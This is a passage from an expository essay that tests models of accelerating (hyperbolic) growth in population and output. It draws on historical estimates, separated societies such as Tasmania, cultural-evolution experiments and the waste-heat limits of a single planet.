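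But the same plot also has a real bend: it looks like one hyperbola until about 1700 and a faster one since. On Kremer's figures, one divided by the population in billions fell by 0.21 per century during the first millennium and by 0.28 per century between 1000 and 1500. From 1700 to 1990 it fell very steadily, by about 0.5 per century.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) reaches a similar result with newer estimates. It finds that population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 BC to 3000 BC, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated slowly, along a curve that would not reach infinity until 3130. Around 1700, the number of people added each year rose about fourfold, and the population moved to a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. After 2000, the population began to fall below that curve.

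So the record seems to contain both a sudden change and periods of smooth acceleration. Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels, and shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. This explanation does not fit the early part of that period, because coal supplied only about 2% of the world's energy even in 1800, and most of the people added in the eighteenth century were in Asia, where hardly anyone used it. Carbon dioxide and population would be closely correlated whatever the reason, since both rose for three centuries. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700, using a model in which history has to pass a series of unlikely steps. He assumes that there were six steps, so his result does little to confirm the date.

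Both readings are compatible with a takeoff. If growth follows a hyperbola, it will keep speeding up unless something stops it, but if it comes in separate modes, it will stay at its present rate until another jump, at a time no one can predict.

### Other dates for infinity

Later researchers have fitted similar curves and found other dates. In 2001, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who study financial crashes, used world population, economic output and share prices and got 2052, give or take ten years. They did not expect these quantities to become infinite either, and took the date as a sign that the present kind of growth would have to end by about then.

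Their population fits show how little the data fix the date. They tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. As Yakovenko reports, each date fitted with a slightly different power in place of von Foerster's 0.99:

| Date of infinite population | Power in the formula | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.88 | 2.14 |
| 2040 | 1.01 | 1.99 |
| 2050 | 1.14 | 1.88 |

Moving the date at which the fitted curve becomes infinite later, while making the acceleration gentler, barely changes the curve over the years already observed. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that even 2100 looks reasonable with a power of 1.17. Von Foerster's margin of five and a half years was valid only if the population stayed on a curve of that type. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that later fits to fuller data gave powers between 0.7 and 1.

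In 2025, Yakovenko published a curve modified to reach a peak instead of infinity. It fits the data well from 1700 to 2023, and it predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. But the world probably passed 8.23 billion in 2026, and it is still adding about 70 million people a year. The United Nations expects growth to continue for another half-century or more. Like von Foerster's curve, Yakovenko's matched past data but failed as a forecast, though his failed almost immediately after publication.

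David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built chance into the model in 2020. In most fits of this kind, a plague or a boom is just an error around a fixed curve. In Roodman's model, good luck makes the economy larger and a larger economy grows faster, so the effects of luck last. The model therefore gives a range of possible histories, and researchers can check whether actual history is typical of that range.

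Roodman fitted his model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The best fit had a growth exponent of about 1.55, which means the growth rate rises by 46% each time output doubles. When he ran the model forward from 2019, output reached infinity by 2047 in half of the simulations. Roodman took this as a warning that the world economy may be unstable. He also pointed out that the model leaves out natural resources, which could run down and turn an explosion into a collapse.

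He also tested how well the model would have predicted each period. For each date, he refitted it to only the earlier data, calculated a range of likely outcomes, and noted where the true figure fell. If the model were right, the true figures would be scattered evenly through these ranges. Instead, output during the industrial era came out high several times in a row, and growth in recent decades came out low. Runs of errors in one direction suggest the model is missing something that lasts for generations, such as the spread of factories or the fall in birth rates.

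By a rough calculation that leaves chance aside, an economy with an exponent of 1.55 must already be growing by about 6.5% a year to reach infinity in 28 years. The world economy was growing by about 3% in 2019. Roodman's model calculates growth from the size of the economy and doesn't take recent growth rates into account. On the same kind of path, an economy growing by 3% would reach infinity in about sixty years, but this would require growth to speed up instead of slowing as it has since the 1960s.

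### The early figures

All these fits depend on figures for times when almost nobody was counting. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, reviewed the evidence in 2020 and concluded that the estimates for most of history are too unreliable to show smooth acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. A few real counts exist, such as the one in AD 2, when officials in Han China recorded about 58 million people. But no one counted the people of the Americas before Columbus, and estimates for 1492 range from under 10 million to over 100 million, a difference of nearly a quarter of Kremer's figure for the whole world in 1500.

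Researchers generally estimate hunter-gatherer populations by multiplying the area where people lived by an assumed population density. Density varies enormously among known hunter-gatherer populations, and it may have fallen when people moved from the tropics into cooler regions with less food. Historians often draw a smooth line between their few fixed points, which is partly why a smooth curve fits the resulting records well.

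Using several sources protects against error less than it seems to. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes four well-known series, including Kremer's, as essentially compiled from the same six datasets. If two of them agree about the year 1000, both figures may come from one scholar's guess.

Figures for output are worse, because they are partly calculated from population. DeLong found that world population grew faster when income per head was higher, a relation that seemed to hold at the low incomes of roughly 1850 to 1950. He then used it in reverse to estimate income in earlier centuries from population growth. Hanson used the resulting output series. If population grew faster in some century than before, DeLong's method gives a higher income per head, which is then multiplied by the larger population. Estimated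 output therefore speeds up even more than population, without any new evidence about output. A model in which technology drives population will naturally fit such a series, since the link between them is already built into the figures.

Even very large errors in the early population estimates would not remove the acceleration in growth over the past twelve thousand years. Kremer puts the population in 10,000 BC at 4 million, which implies growth of about 0.04% a year up to the year 1. If the true figure was ten times as high, growth was only about 0.015% a year. Both rates are far below the 0.45% of the late eighteenth century and the 2% of the 1960s.

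The smooth-curve and sudden-jump accounts differ over what happened in between, which is uncertain. Defenders of acceleration can also object that Garfinkel mainly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which means an exponent of exactly 2. An exponent of 1.5 would still produce a runaway. That objection is fair, but weaker feedback is harder to detect in poor data, so the claim of acceleration has less support than Kremer's regression seemed to give it.

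### One history and several causes

Better figures would still not show why growth sped up, because different explanations can produce the same population curve. The economist Ester Boserup argued that people adopt new farming methods when there are too many of them to live by the old ones. Ronald Lee combined this with Malthus's theory and, like Kremer, got accelerating growth. In Lee's model, people invent more when they are hungry, while in Kremer's, each person invents at the same rate, hungry or not, and total invention rises because there are more people.

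Kremer therefore looks for evidence other than population to distinguish between the models. If hunger drove invention, he argues, rising incomes should have made people invent less, yet in recent centuries incomes and the rate of invention rose together. This is a better argument than any fit to the population curve. He also considers a model in which existing technology leads to new technology regardless of how many people there are. He rejects it because technology is far more advanced than it was in 1950, but productivity growth has not sped up to match. Jones pointed out that the same fact is evidence against the simplest version of Kremer's own model.

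Separate events can also accelerate growth without any loop. The economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian estimated in 2011 that the potato accounted for about a quarter of the population growth in Europe, Asia and Africa between 1700 and 1900. Andean farmers had domesticated it thousands of years earlier, and it reached Europe after Columbus. The benefit came from joining two hemispheres that had developed crops separately, which could happen only once, even if we count the potato and the ships that carried it as products of the loop. If much of the speed-up after 1700 came from sharing crops in this way, extrapolating a curve fitted to those centuries would wrongly assume that a one-time gain will continue.

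Ediev attributes the fast population growth of recent centuries mainly to falling deaths, particularly among children. That fits the feedback well enough, because people had to discover vaccination and clean water. It also explains why growth had to slow, since once child mortality has fallen from 40% to 2%, it can fall by only 2 more points.

### What would be a fair test

A test of the loop should start with a prediction fixed in advance. Von Foerster's formula predicted population well for thirty years and then failed, which makes it more useful than many later models that have only been fitted to past data. The test data should also be independent of the theory, which rules out output estimates derived from population growth. The model should then be compared with simpler ones, because it may fit the data well but no better than they do.

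The economist William Nordhaus designed tests that don't use ancient figures. In 2015 he asked whether improvements in computing were about to set off runaway economic growth. The answer depends on how easily computers can replace other things. Farming became far more productive in the twentieth century, but people did not want much more food, so they spent a smaller share of their income on it, and industries that improved more slowly came to make up more of the economy. If the same happens with computing, its rapid progress will affect less and less of the economy. If firms can instead use computers in place of workers and ordinary machines, computing will come to dominate the economy.

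Nordhaus tested whether the economy was moving towards a singularity of this second kind. If it were, the owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, computers and software should make up a growing share of capital, and productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. He found slow rises in the two shares but no acceleration in productivity or wages, and concluded that a singularity was not near. Even the favourable trends, if they continued, would take many decades to bring one about. His data end before the large AI investments of the 2020s, so repeating the tests now could give a different answer.

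A similar test is possible for the growth exponent. Suppose world output is growing by 3% a year. If Roodman's exponent of 1.55 holds from now on, growth should reach about 4.5% within twenty years. Under ordinary exponential growth, it would still be 3%. The economy would by then be only about 14% larger on the first path than on the second, a difference that a war or a long recession could easily hide. The growth rate would be a better test than the size of the economy, as it was for population in the 1970s, when growth had already fallen below what von Foerster's formula predicted but the population itself had not.

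## Testing the models on separated societies and in the laboratory

World population figures record only one history, however good they become. Nobody can rerun the centuries before 1700 with half as many people to see whether growth would still have sped up. Carmel's survey has the same limit because it follows a single line of largest polities. A fairer test of the loop between people and ideas would need several populations that started out alike, differed in size and could not copy one another.

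The end of the last ice age produced something close to that. From about 10,000 BC the ice sheets melted and the sea rose over the land bridges, which nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Kremer compared these regions as they were around 1500, just after Columbus had begun to reconnect them.

### Five regions in order of size

If the growth rate rises with population, the region with the most land, and so the most people at the start, should pull ahead. Kremer's model gives the size of the lead. A region with land area T and starting density d₀ should after t years have a density of

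d(t) = 1 / (1/d₀ − k·T·t)

where k is the extra growth that each additional person brings. Kremer gave every region the same starting density, about three people per 100 square kilometres. He then chose k so that the formula matched the Old World in 1500, and calculated the other densities.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in the model | Technology around 1500 |
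|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by choice of k) | iron, printing, ocean-going ships |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 | farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 | hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 | hunting and gathering, with simpler tools |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | not given | none: the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after isolation |

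The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. If the two were unrelated, the four inhabited regions would rank in that order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included. The formula also explains why Australia had about the same population density as Tasmania, despite having over 100 times as much land. Both were too small for growth to speed up noticeably in 11,500 years.

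The formula fits the Americas badly. On Kremer's low estimate of 14 million people, they were six times as densely populated as the formula predicts, and at 50 million they would have been more than twenty times as dense. The formula also needs a suspiciously strong feedback to match the Old World, about 3.35 percentage points of extra growth per billion people, while Kremer's own regression on world population gave 0.52. He suggests that the starting population may have been larger than he assumed. With 10 million people in 10,000 BC and sub-Saharan Africa treated separately, the model's figure for the Americas rises to about 0.2 people per square kilometre, which is closer but still too low.

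The odds of 1 in 24 are evidence only against pure chance, not against other explanations. Jared Diamond, whose account of Tasmania Kremer used, has argued that Eurasia also had more wild species worth domesticating. Of the 14 large mammals that people domesticated in earlier times, 13 came from Eurasia or North Africa. Diamond's explanation predicts much the same ranking, but because land supplies useful species such as wheat and oxen, whether or not more people have more ideas. With only four inhabited regions to compare, nobody can separate the effect of population from the effect of the available species.

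The ranking also depends on how we divide the world. Kremer includes sub-Saharan Africa in the Old World because some contact crossed the Sahara, though he calls the technological contact extremely limited. Counted separately, sub-Saharan Africa would have had less land than the Americas, yet its smiths smelted iron, which no Native American society did. The extinction on Flinders Island may have had nothing to do with lost skills. *Life on the edge*, which examines early hunter-gatherers on Malta, notes that small, isolated groups risk demographic instability. On an island of 680 square kilometres, a drought or a run of childless couples might have been enough to wipe out the population.

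Kremer adds Britain, which the sea cut off around 5500 BC. Immigrants brought farming about 1,500 years later and metalworking around 2300 BC. This is good evidence that isolated places miss out on other people's inventions, but they would miss out whatever caused those inventions. He also adds Japan, relying on an encyclopaedia that made its early inhabitants sound very primitive. Archaeologists have since dated pottery there to more than 15,000 years ago, making it some of the oldest in the world.

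### What Tasmania lost

Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* calls Tasmania's isolation the longest in known human history. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that this isolation both slowed invention and caused the Tasmanians to lose skills their ancestors had.

In his model, every learner copies the most skilled person of the older generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger population has more chances of producing one of those. In each generation, average skill changes by

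Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. If α is eight times β, skill holds steady in a population of about 1,700 and declines in a smaller one. For a harder skill, with α nine times β, the threshold is about 4,600. Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* puts Tasmania's population at about 4,000 in the eighteenth century, so with these made-up values it would have kept the first skill and lost the second.

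Even if Henrich is right, his loop is much weaker than Kremer's. Doubling the population doubles the rate of improvement in Kremer's model, but in Henrich's it only adds a fixed amount to the rate, because the rate depends on the logarithm of population. If each unit of skill raises the food supply by a fixed percentage, growth above the threshold still speeds up, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date.

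The archaeological evidence for a loss is thin. Henrich credited the Tasmanians with about 24 tools and the mainlanders with hundreds more. *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) compared the tools that four Aboriginal peoples used to get food.

| People | Tools | Tool parts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 11 | 14 |
| Tiwi | 10 | 16 |
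| Groote Eylandt | 15 | 34 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |

None of the four peoples compared had hundreds of tools, and Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the range without being outliers. But two of the other three peoples, the Tiwi and the people of Groote Eylandt, also live on islands. The only mainlanders, the Arrernte of central Australia, had tools with three times as many parts as the Tasmanians'. That is roughly what Henrich would expect, although four peoples are too few to settle whether he is right.

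Collard and colleagues are more convincing about what the Tasmanians gave up. The only tools the Tasmanians certainly stopped making were bone points, probably about 4,000 years ago. They had made these by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. They kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. A population large enough to preserve those skills should also have been able to remember how to make bone points, so perhaps the Tasmanians no longer needed them. The points may have been used to make clothes.

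The other supposed loss is fishing. In the 1960s, the archaeologist Rhys Jones noticed that fish bones disappeared from rubbish heaps in north-west Tasmania about 3,500 years ago. But some historical records describe Tasmanians eating fish, and the older bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Even if Tasmanians did stop eating fish, that need not be a sign of decline. The first farmers in Britain ate no seafood, even on the coast, and their population seems to have been growing fast.

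### Counting tools

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd counted the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools that ten Pacific island societies used around the time of European contact, and scored each tool by its number of parts. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which scores 1, and a baited bamboo crab trap, which scores 16.

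Larger island populations had more tools and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Across that range, populations ten times larger had about twice as many tools. Contact with other islands also seemed to help, though less clearly. Yap traded widely and had 43 kinds of tool, while Santa Cruz, only slightly smaller but more isolated, had 24, but the Trobriand Islanders, who also traded widely, had 19.

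Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the general link. They found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two supported the link.

| Sample | Way of life | Did population size predict the technology? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Pacific island societies | farming and fishing | yes |
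| 40 societies on several continents | farming and herding | yes |
| 20 societies worldwide | hunting and gathering | no, but the risk of food shortage did |
| the same 20, with more measures | hunting and gathering | no, but risk and mobility did |
| 49 societies worldwide | hunting and gathering | no, but risk did |
| 85 societies in western North America | hunting and gathering | no, but environmental risk did |
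| stone points in Texas over 12,600 years | hunting and gathering | no, but global temperature did |
| a change of fishing gear in California | hunting and gathering | no, an economic explanation fitted better |

The risk explanation is that people who would starve if a hunt failed make more specialised tools, which tend to have more parts. It does well in the table, but the six negative results for population size aren't all independent, since two of them use the same 20 societies. The positive results are also fairly strong. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts.

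Henrich replied that the population figures for hunter-gatherers are unreliable. His model depends on how many people can learn from one another, and on a continent tools and ideas pass between neighbouring peoples, so counting only one people leaves out many of those its members learn from. Kline and Boyd had chosen islands for that reason. Collard and colleagues answered that most of the hunter-gatherer populations were estimated in the same way as the farming populations, and that Henrich accepts the results for farmers. They also pointed out that hunter-gatherers have simpler tools in richer environments, where there are usually more of them. Better population figures would support the theory only if they reversed that pattern. This is a strong answer to the complaint about bad figures, but it doesn't show how many people each hunter could learn from.

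Vaesen and colleagues also criticize the model itself. Most studies of small societies find that children learn mainly from their parents, and population size makes no difference to skill in simulations where children learn only from their parents, or where people copy whatever is most common. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population had a much smaller effect when they defined complexity by how much the parts of a technology depend on one another.

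Larger farming societies do seem to have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that this may be because they can support full-time specialists, and neither of the favourable studies took specialisation into account. Kremer's loop could work through specialists as well as gifted amateurs, so this explanation wouldn't weaken it much. The negative results for hunter-gatherers are a bigger problem for his claim that one relationship holds from a million years ago to the twentieth century.

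### Learning in groups

In a laboratory, researchers can decide how many people learn together. Maxime Derex and his colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people make virtual arrowheads, which was easy, and virtual fishing nets, which was hard. After each attempt, players saw the others' scores and could study one other player's method. The larger groups lost less of what they had learned at the start, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

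Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues (2014) used chains of ten "generations", in which each person learned from the people before. Some learners could see the work of five predecessors and others of only one. In the first experiment they had to reproduce a picture with image-editing software, and performance improved over the generations only among learners with five predecessors. The second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots, and the skill faded faster when each learner had one predecessor. By the end of both experiments, everyone with five predecessors did better than everyone with one.

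Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, got the opposite result in an experiment where 543 students built paper planes. Each student studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation and then built one. Over eight generations, flights became 1.2 metres longer when students saw one plane, 0.2 metres longer when they saw two, and 0.2 metres shorter when they saw four. Students who worked alone and built eight planes in a row gained 1.4 metres, though they had more practice.

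The larger groups did start with better planes to copy. But the students had to look at all of them, and the more planes they saw, the less their own resembled any of them. Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too much to hold in mind. In the two earlier experiments, people could use the scores to pick the best performer and ignore the rest. So a larger population may help only if people have a way of finding the good ideas in it, such as prices, prizes or scientific journals.

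None of these experiments comes close to testing a takeoff. The largest group had 16 members, and the experimenters fixed the population, so making better nets could not increase the number of players. *Complexity and technological evolution* adds that the experiment with arrowheads and nets tested whether groups could maintain a complex technology, not whether they could develop a more complex one.

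### When partly separate groups do better

An experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016) casts doubt on the expectation that a more unified civilization improves faster. Groups of six people mixed virtual ingredients to find a remedy for a disease. Good mixtures became ingredients for better ones along two separate lines of discovery, and the best remedies combined products from both lines. In some groups everyone could see everyone else's results, while in others people could see only part of the group at a time and information moved slowly between the parts.

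The partly connected groups found complex remedies that no fully connected group found. In the fully connected groups, everyone could see the best result so far and copied it, so the whole group worked on one line of remedies. Copying was sensible for each player, but it left nobody working on the other line, so the group had too little variety to combine.

A made-up example shows why some separation could be best. Suppose six people are split into teams, each team picks one of two lines at random, and larger teams are more likely to reach the end of their line. The teams then share their results, so the six people can make the best remedy if at least one team has finished each line.

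| How the six people work | Chance that a team finishes its line | Chance that the six finish both lines |
|---|---|---|
| one team of six | 95% | 0% |
| two teams of three | 60% | 18% |
| three pairs | 30% | 11% |
| six people alone | 5% | 2% |

One big team almost always finishes a line, but only one, while people on their own try both and rarely finish either. In 2018 Derex, Boyd and Perreault found the same pattern in a larger simulation, where an intermediate amount of separation gave the fastest progress. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models whole populations that innovate separately and exchange occasional migrants, who bring the two sets of ideas together. Some of the new combinations let the land support more people, and the larger population can then maintain more ideas.

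The result depends on the kind of problem. Derex and Boyd designed a task in which a group had to explore two lines to do well. With only one line, fully connected groups would presumably have done best. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched a hidden landscape for the best place to drill for oil. Groups did better when information spread faster through their networks, although Mason and Watts had expected the opposite because a group could easily settle on a mediocre spot.

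The spread of the potato after 1492 was a gain of the same kind, because it brought together crops that two hemispheres had developed separately. If the hemispheres had been in close contact all along, Andean farmers might have given up on the potato early and grown wheat. But the separation also kept the potato from everyone else until the sixteenth century.

This puts two of the premises in tension. As civilization comes closer to being one system, good ideas reach everyone faster, but there may be fewer different ideas to combine. How serious this is today depends on how separate people's work still is. Firms keep secrets, scientists specialise, and laboratories in different countries often try different methods, so a global communication network need not make everyone work on the same thing. But a global brain that steered everybody towards the current best answer would be the fully connected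 group on a very large scale.

### Seshat

The Seshat databank records features of past societies in a form that researchers can compare statistically. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues used it to study 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They combined 51 variables into nine measures, which included population, territory, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and money. A single weighted combination of the nine accounted for about 77% of the variation among societies. If the measures had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 11%. The pattern was similar in different parts of the world, so societies that had little or no contact seem to have developed in much the same way.

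Some of the correlation is unsurprising, since a state with ten million people needs officials and roads. The 414 societies also amount to far fewer independent cases, because many succeeded one another in the same region or borrowed from their neighbours. And a common path doesn't imply that change accelerates. Turchin and colleagues describe long periods with little change, broken by sudden large rises.

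A reanalysis by Jaeweon Shin and colleagues (2020) bears more directly on self-improvement. They found that societies first grew to a size at which growth tended to stall. Writing, money and other ways of handling information then developed, and some societies later became much larger. This fits the idea that better methods make further growth possible, although the order of events alone doesn't show that writing caused the growth.

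Historians have criticised Seshat's coding, partly because research assistants did much of it and specialists did not check every entry. The databank also lacks evidence on many points, especially for societies without writing. A 2019 paper in *Nature* used the databank to argue that belief in moralising gods came after large societies. Other researchers showed that the result depended on treating missing evidence about such beliefs as evidence that nobody held them, and the authors retracted the paper in 2021. The complexity study instead estimated missing values many times over. Its main correlation is also strong enough that a moderate number of coding errors would be unlikely to remove it.

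### How often farming, states and industry began

People began farming independently in perhaps ten or more regions, including the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. States arose in about six places with little or no outside example. This repetition suggests that both developments were likely.

The cases share a cause, though. People lived without farming for most of their history, then took it up on several continents within a few thousand years of the end of the ice age. The anthropologists Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the ice-age climate had been too dry and changeable for farming to be worthwhile. If so, a change in the climate started the process, and the many origins of farming show what people tend to do once the climate is warm and stable. Farming didn't always lead to states. People in the highlands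 of New Guinea have farmed for at least 7,000 years and had no state until Europeans imposed one.

Where states did follow, they took around 5,000 years to appear in Mesopotamia and closer to 7,000 in Mexico. This is at least the order Kremer would predict, since the Eastern Hemisphere is larger.

Industrial growth began independently only once, in Britain, and other countries then copied it. This doesn't show that it was improbable, because the first case ruled out a second independent one. The Americas were the only other large trial, and Europeans ended it in 1492. Mexico's first states had appeared more than 3,000 years after Mesopotamia's, so even if Mexico had been on the same path, it would have been thousands of years away from industrial growth. Within Eurasia, Song China had paper money, printed books and a large coal-burning iron industry by the eleventh century, but no lasting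 acceleration in growth followed.

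## What confinement to one planet does to the process

Historians can compare Mexico with Mesopotamia because an ocean kept them apart. No such barrier divides people today, and a civilization that fills its planet differs from a society with neighbours in three ways. Its supply of energy and materials is finite. The damage it does stays on the planet and affects it in turn. And it has no other civilization to copy solutions from or to take its place if it fails.

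A second Earth would help far more with the lack of a replacement than with limits on energy. Energy use growing by 2.3% a year doubles in about 30 years, so an extra planet would postpone any limit on energy by only that long. But if something went wrong on one planet, people on the other could see what happened and resettle it afterwards.

The finite supply of materials is a less strict limit than the finite supply of energy. The copper in a discarded wire is still on Earth, and people can recover it if they have enough energy. They can't recover energy in the same way, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, which has to leave the planet.

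### The waste-heat limit

People use roughly 19 terawatts (19 trillion watts) of power. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, some 6,300 times as much. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would rise almost tenfold in a century, reach about 17,000 terawatts after three centuries, and match the absorbed sunlight after about 385 years.

The Soviet climate scientist Mikhail Budyko gave a similar warning in 1969, which Balbi and Lingam (2024) quote in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. He expected waste heat to match the energy arriving from the sun in less than two hundred years, because energy use was then growing by about 5% a year. Slower growth since then has moved the date from before 2170 to about 2410.

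The Earth would become uninhabitable before that. A planet's temperature settles where it gives off as much heat as it receives, and the heat it gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If Q is waste heat, S the sunlight the Earth absorbs and T₀ its average temperature without waste heat (288 kelvin, or 15 °C), then

T = T₀·(1 + Q/S)^(1/4)

When Q equals S, the average temperature is about 69 °C. The table applies the formula to some earlier thresholds, most of which Balbi and Lingam discuss.

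| Warming from waste heat alone | Possible effect | Energy use (terawatts) | Years from now at 2.3% growth | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | similar to all global warming up to about 2015 | 1,700 | 197 | 450 |
| 6 °C | collapse of ecosystems worldwide | 10,300 | 277 | 633 |
| 12 °C | large regions too hot for people and other mammals | 21,300 | 309 | 706 |
| 42 °C | the planet starts losing its water | 86,900 | 371 | 847 |
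| 54 °C | waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 120,000 | 385 | 879 |

The growth rate matters far more than any other assumption. Balbi and Lingam's figure for present energy use is nearer 20.5 terawatts, but starting there brings the dates in the 2.3% column forward by only about three years. Cutting the waste heat from each unit of energy by nine-tenths would delay those dates by only a century. The formula leaves out changes in clouds and air, so it is a rough guide rather than a climate forecast. For now, waste heat has only about 1.5% of the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added.

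The source of the energy also matters. Fossil and nuclear fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored, while wind turbines use energy that is already moving through the air. Solar panels add heat only if they reflect less sunlight than whatever they cover. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight it receives, so perfectly black panels would add heat equal to roughly 30% of the power they collect. At 2.3% growth, this delays the dates by about 50 years. Perfect panels covering the whole planet would supply about 173,000 terawatts and warm it by about 27 °C. Energy use would reach that level in about 400 years, and further growth would need power from elsewhere.

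This limit leaves room for a takeoff, because energy use could rise more than 500-fold before waste heat warmed the planet by 6 °C, but it would keep a takeoff in energy use short. If energy use started growing at 2.3% a year and followed the growth exponent of 1.55 that Roodman estimated for world output, it would match the absorbed sunlight in about 80 years, instead of the 385 it would take at a constant 2.3%.

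### Knowledge without more energy

A takeoff in knowledge might need much less energy. An LED bulb gives as much light as a filament bulb using about a sixth of the electricity, and the world economy has grown faster than its energy use for decades. A correct theory takes no more energy to remember than a false one. If x in the growth equation is knowledge, the waste-heat limit doesn't apply to it directly.

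Energy still limits knowledge indirectly, because people need it for laboratories, telescopes and computers. Each task also has a maximum efficiency. An LED bulb could become perhaps two or three times as efficient before it turned all its electricity into light. Growth could continue without more energy only if people kept finding new things worth having that need very little of it.

Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, warn that astronomers who extrapolate exponential growth tend to ignore how people and technology affect each other. They use ten scenarios for the Earth a thousand years from now, all assuming that humans survive. The air holds about 70 times as much carbon dioxide as today in one scenario, and has the same composition as before farming began in three others. Futures researchers designed the scenarios to be consistent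 but didn't assign them probabilities, so we can't use them to tell how likely a civilization is to keep advancing without altering its planet.

### Models of a planet and its people

Adam Frank, one of the astrobiologists who proposed the idea of planetary intelligence, has helped to build several models in which a civilization's damage returns to it. The simplest appears in Frank and Sullivan (2013), *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective*. A population N lives off a renewable source of energy E, such as a forest:

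dE/dt = bE(1 − E/K) − aEN

dN/dt = caEN − dN

The forest regrows at a rate b until it reaches its natural size K. Each person harvests it with efficiency a, the harvest supports new people at a rate c, and people die at a rate d. When the forest and the population both stop changing, the forest's size is d/(ca), so better harvesting leaves a smaller forest.

Better tools can also reduce the population. Suppose people harvest just well enough to keep the forest at half its natural size. If better saws then double their efficiency, the forest settles at a quarter of its natural size and supports 25% fewer people. Each logger has a better tool, but the society as a whole can do less than before, so the improvement hasn't added to its capacity for further improvement.

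*The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank and colleagues, 2018) models a civilization whose use of a resource helps its population grow but also changes the planet in ways that then hold the population back. *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (Savitch, Frank and colleagues, 2021) describes three kinds of outcome. In a soft landing, the population levels off at a size the planet can support. In a die-off, it overshoots that size and loses many of its members before it steadies. In a collapse, it falls towards zero. Some of the model civilizations collapsed even though they switched to a cleaner resource, because they switched too late.

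The 2021 model replaces the general "state of the planet" with temperature, T, and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, P. People add carbon dioxide in proportion to their numbers. The model has no separate variable for technology, and instead treats the added carbon dioxide as a measure of technical progress. If R₀ is the population's growth rate before industry, technology raises it to

R₊ = R₀·(1 + (P − P₀)/ΔP)

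and warming takes away

R₋ = R₀·((T − T₀)/ΔT)²

P₀ and T₀ are the starting values, ΔP is the extra carbon dioxide that comes with a doubling of the growth rate, and ΔT is the warming that cancels the original growth rate. Food production sets a maximum population. Near that maximum, the equations imply that population settles at

maximum / (1 + ((T − T₀)/ΔT)²)

If the maximum is 10 billion and ΔT is 5 °C, the planet supports 8 billion people after 2.5 °C of warming, 5 billion after 5 °C and 2 billion after 10 °C.

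Savitch and colleagues fitted the model to Earth's population and temperature since 1820, and it follows both closely. Much of the fit comes from adjusting the model's parameters to match the data.

| Part of the model | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| 1.29 billion people and 284 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 1820 | approximate historical values |
| birth rate | an assumed 25 years between births |
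| death rate | adjusted until the curve matched the population record |
| carbon dioxide per person | adjusted until the curve matched the temperature record |
| benefit of technology (ΔP = 30 parts per million) | a rough, order-of-magnitude choice |
| tolerance for warming (ΔT = 5 °C) | chosen from the range that climate reports consider |

The historical record hardly tests the part of the model that produces the decline. With a tolerance of 5 °C, the warming since 1820 would so far have reduced growth by less than a tenth of its original rate. The model's assumption about the benefit of technology is also doubtful. It assumes that more technology always means faster population growth unless the planet is nearly full or too hot, but growth slowed after the 1960s because people chose to have fewer children.

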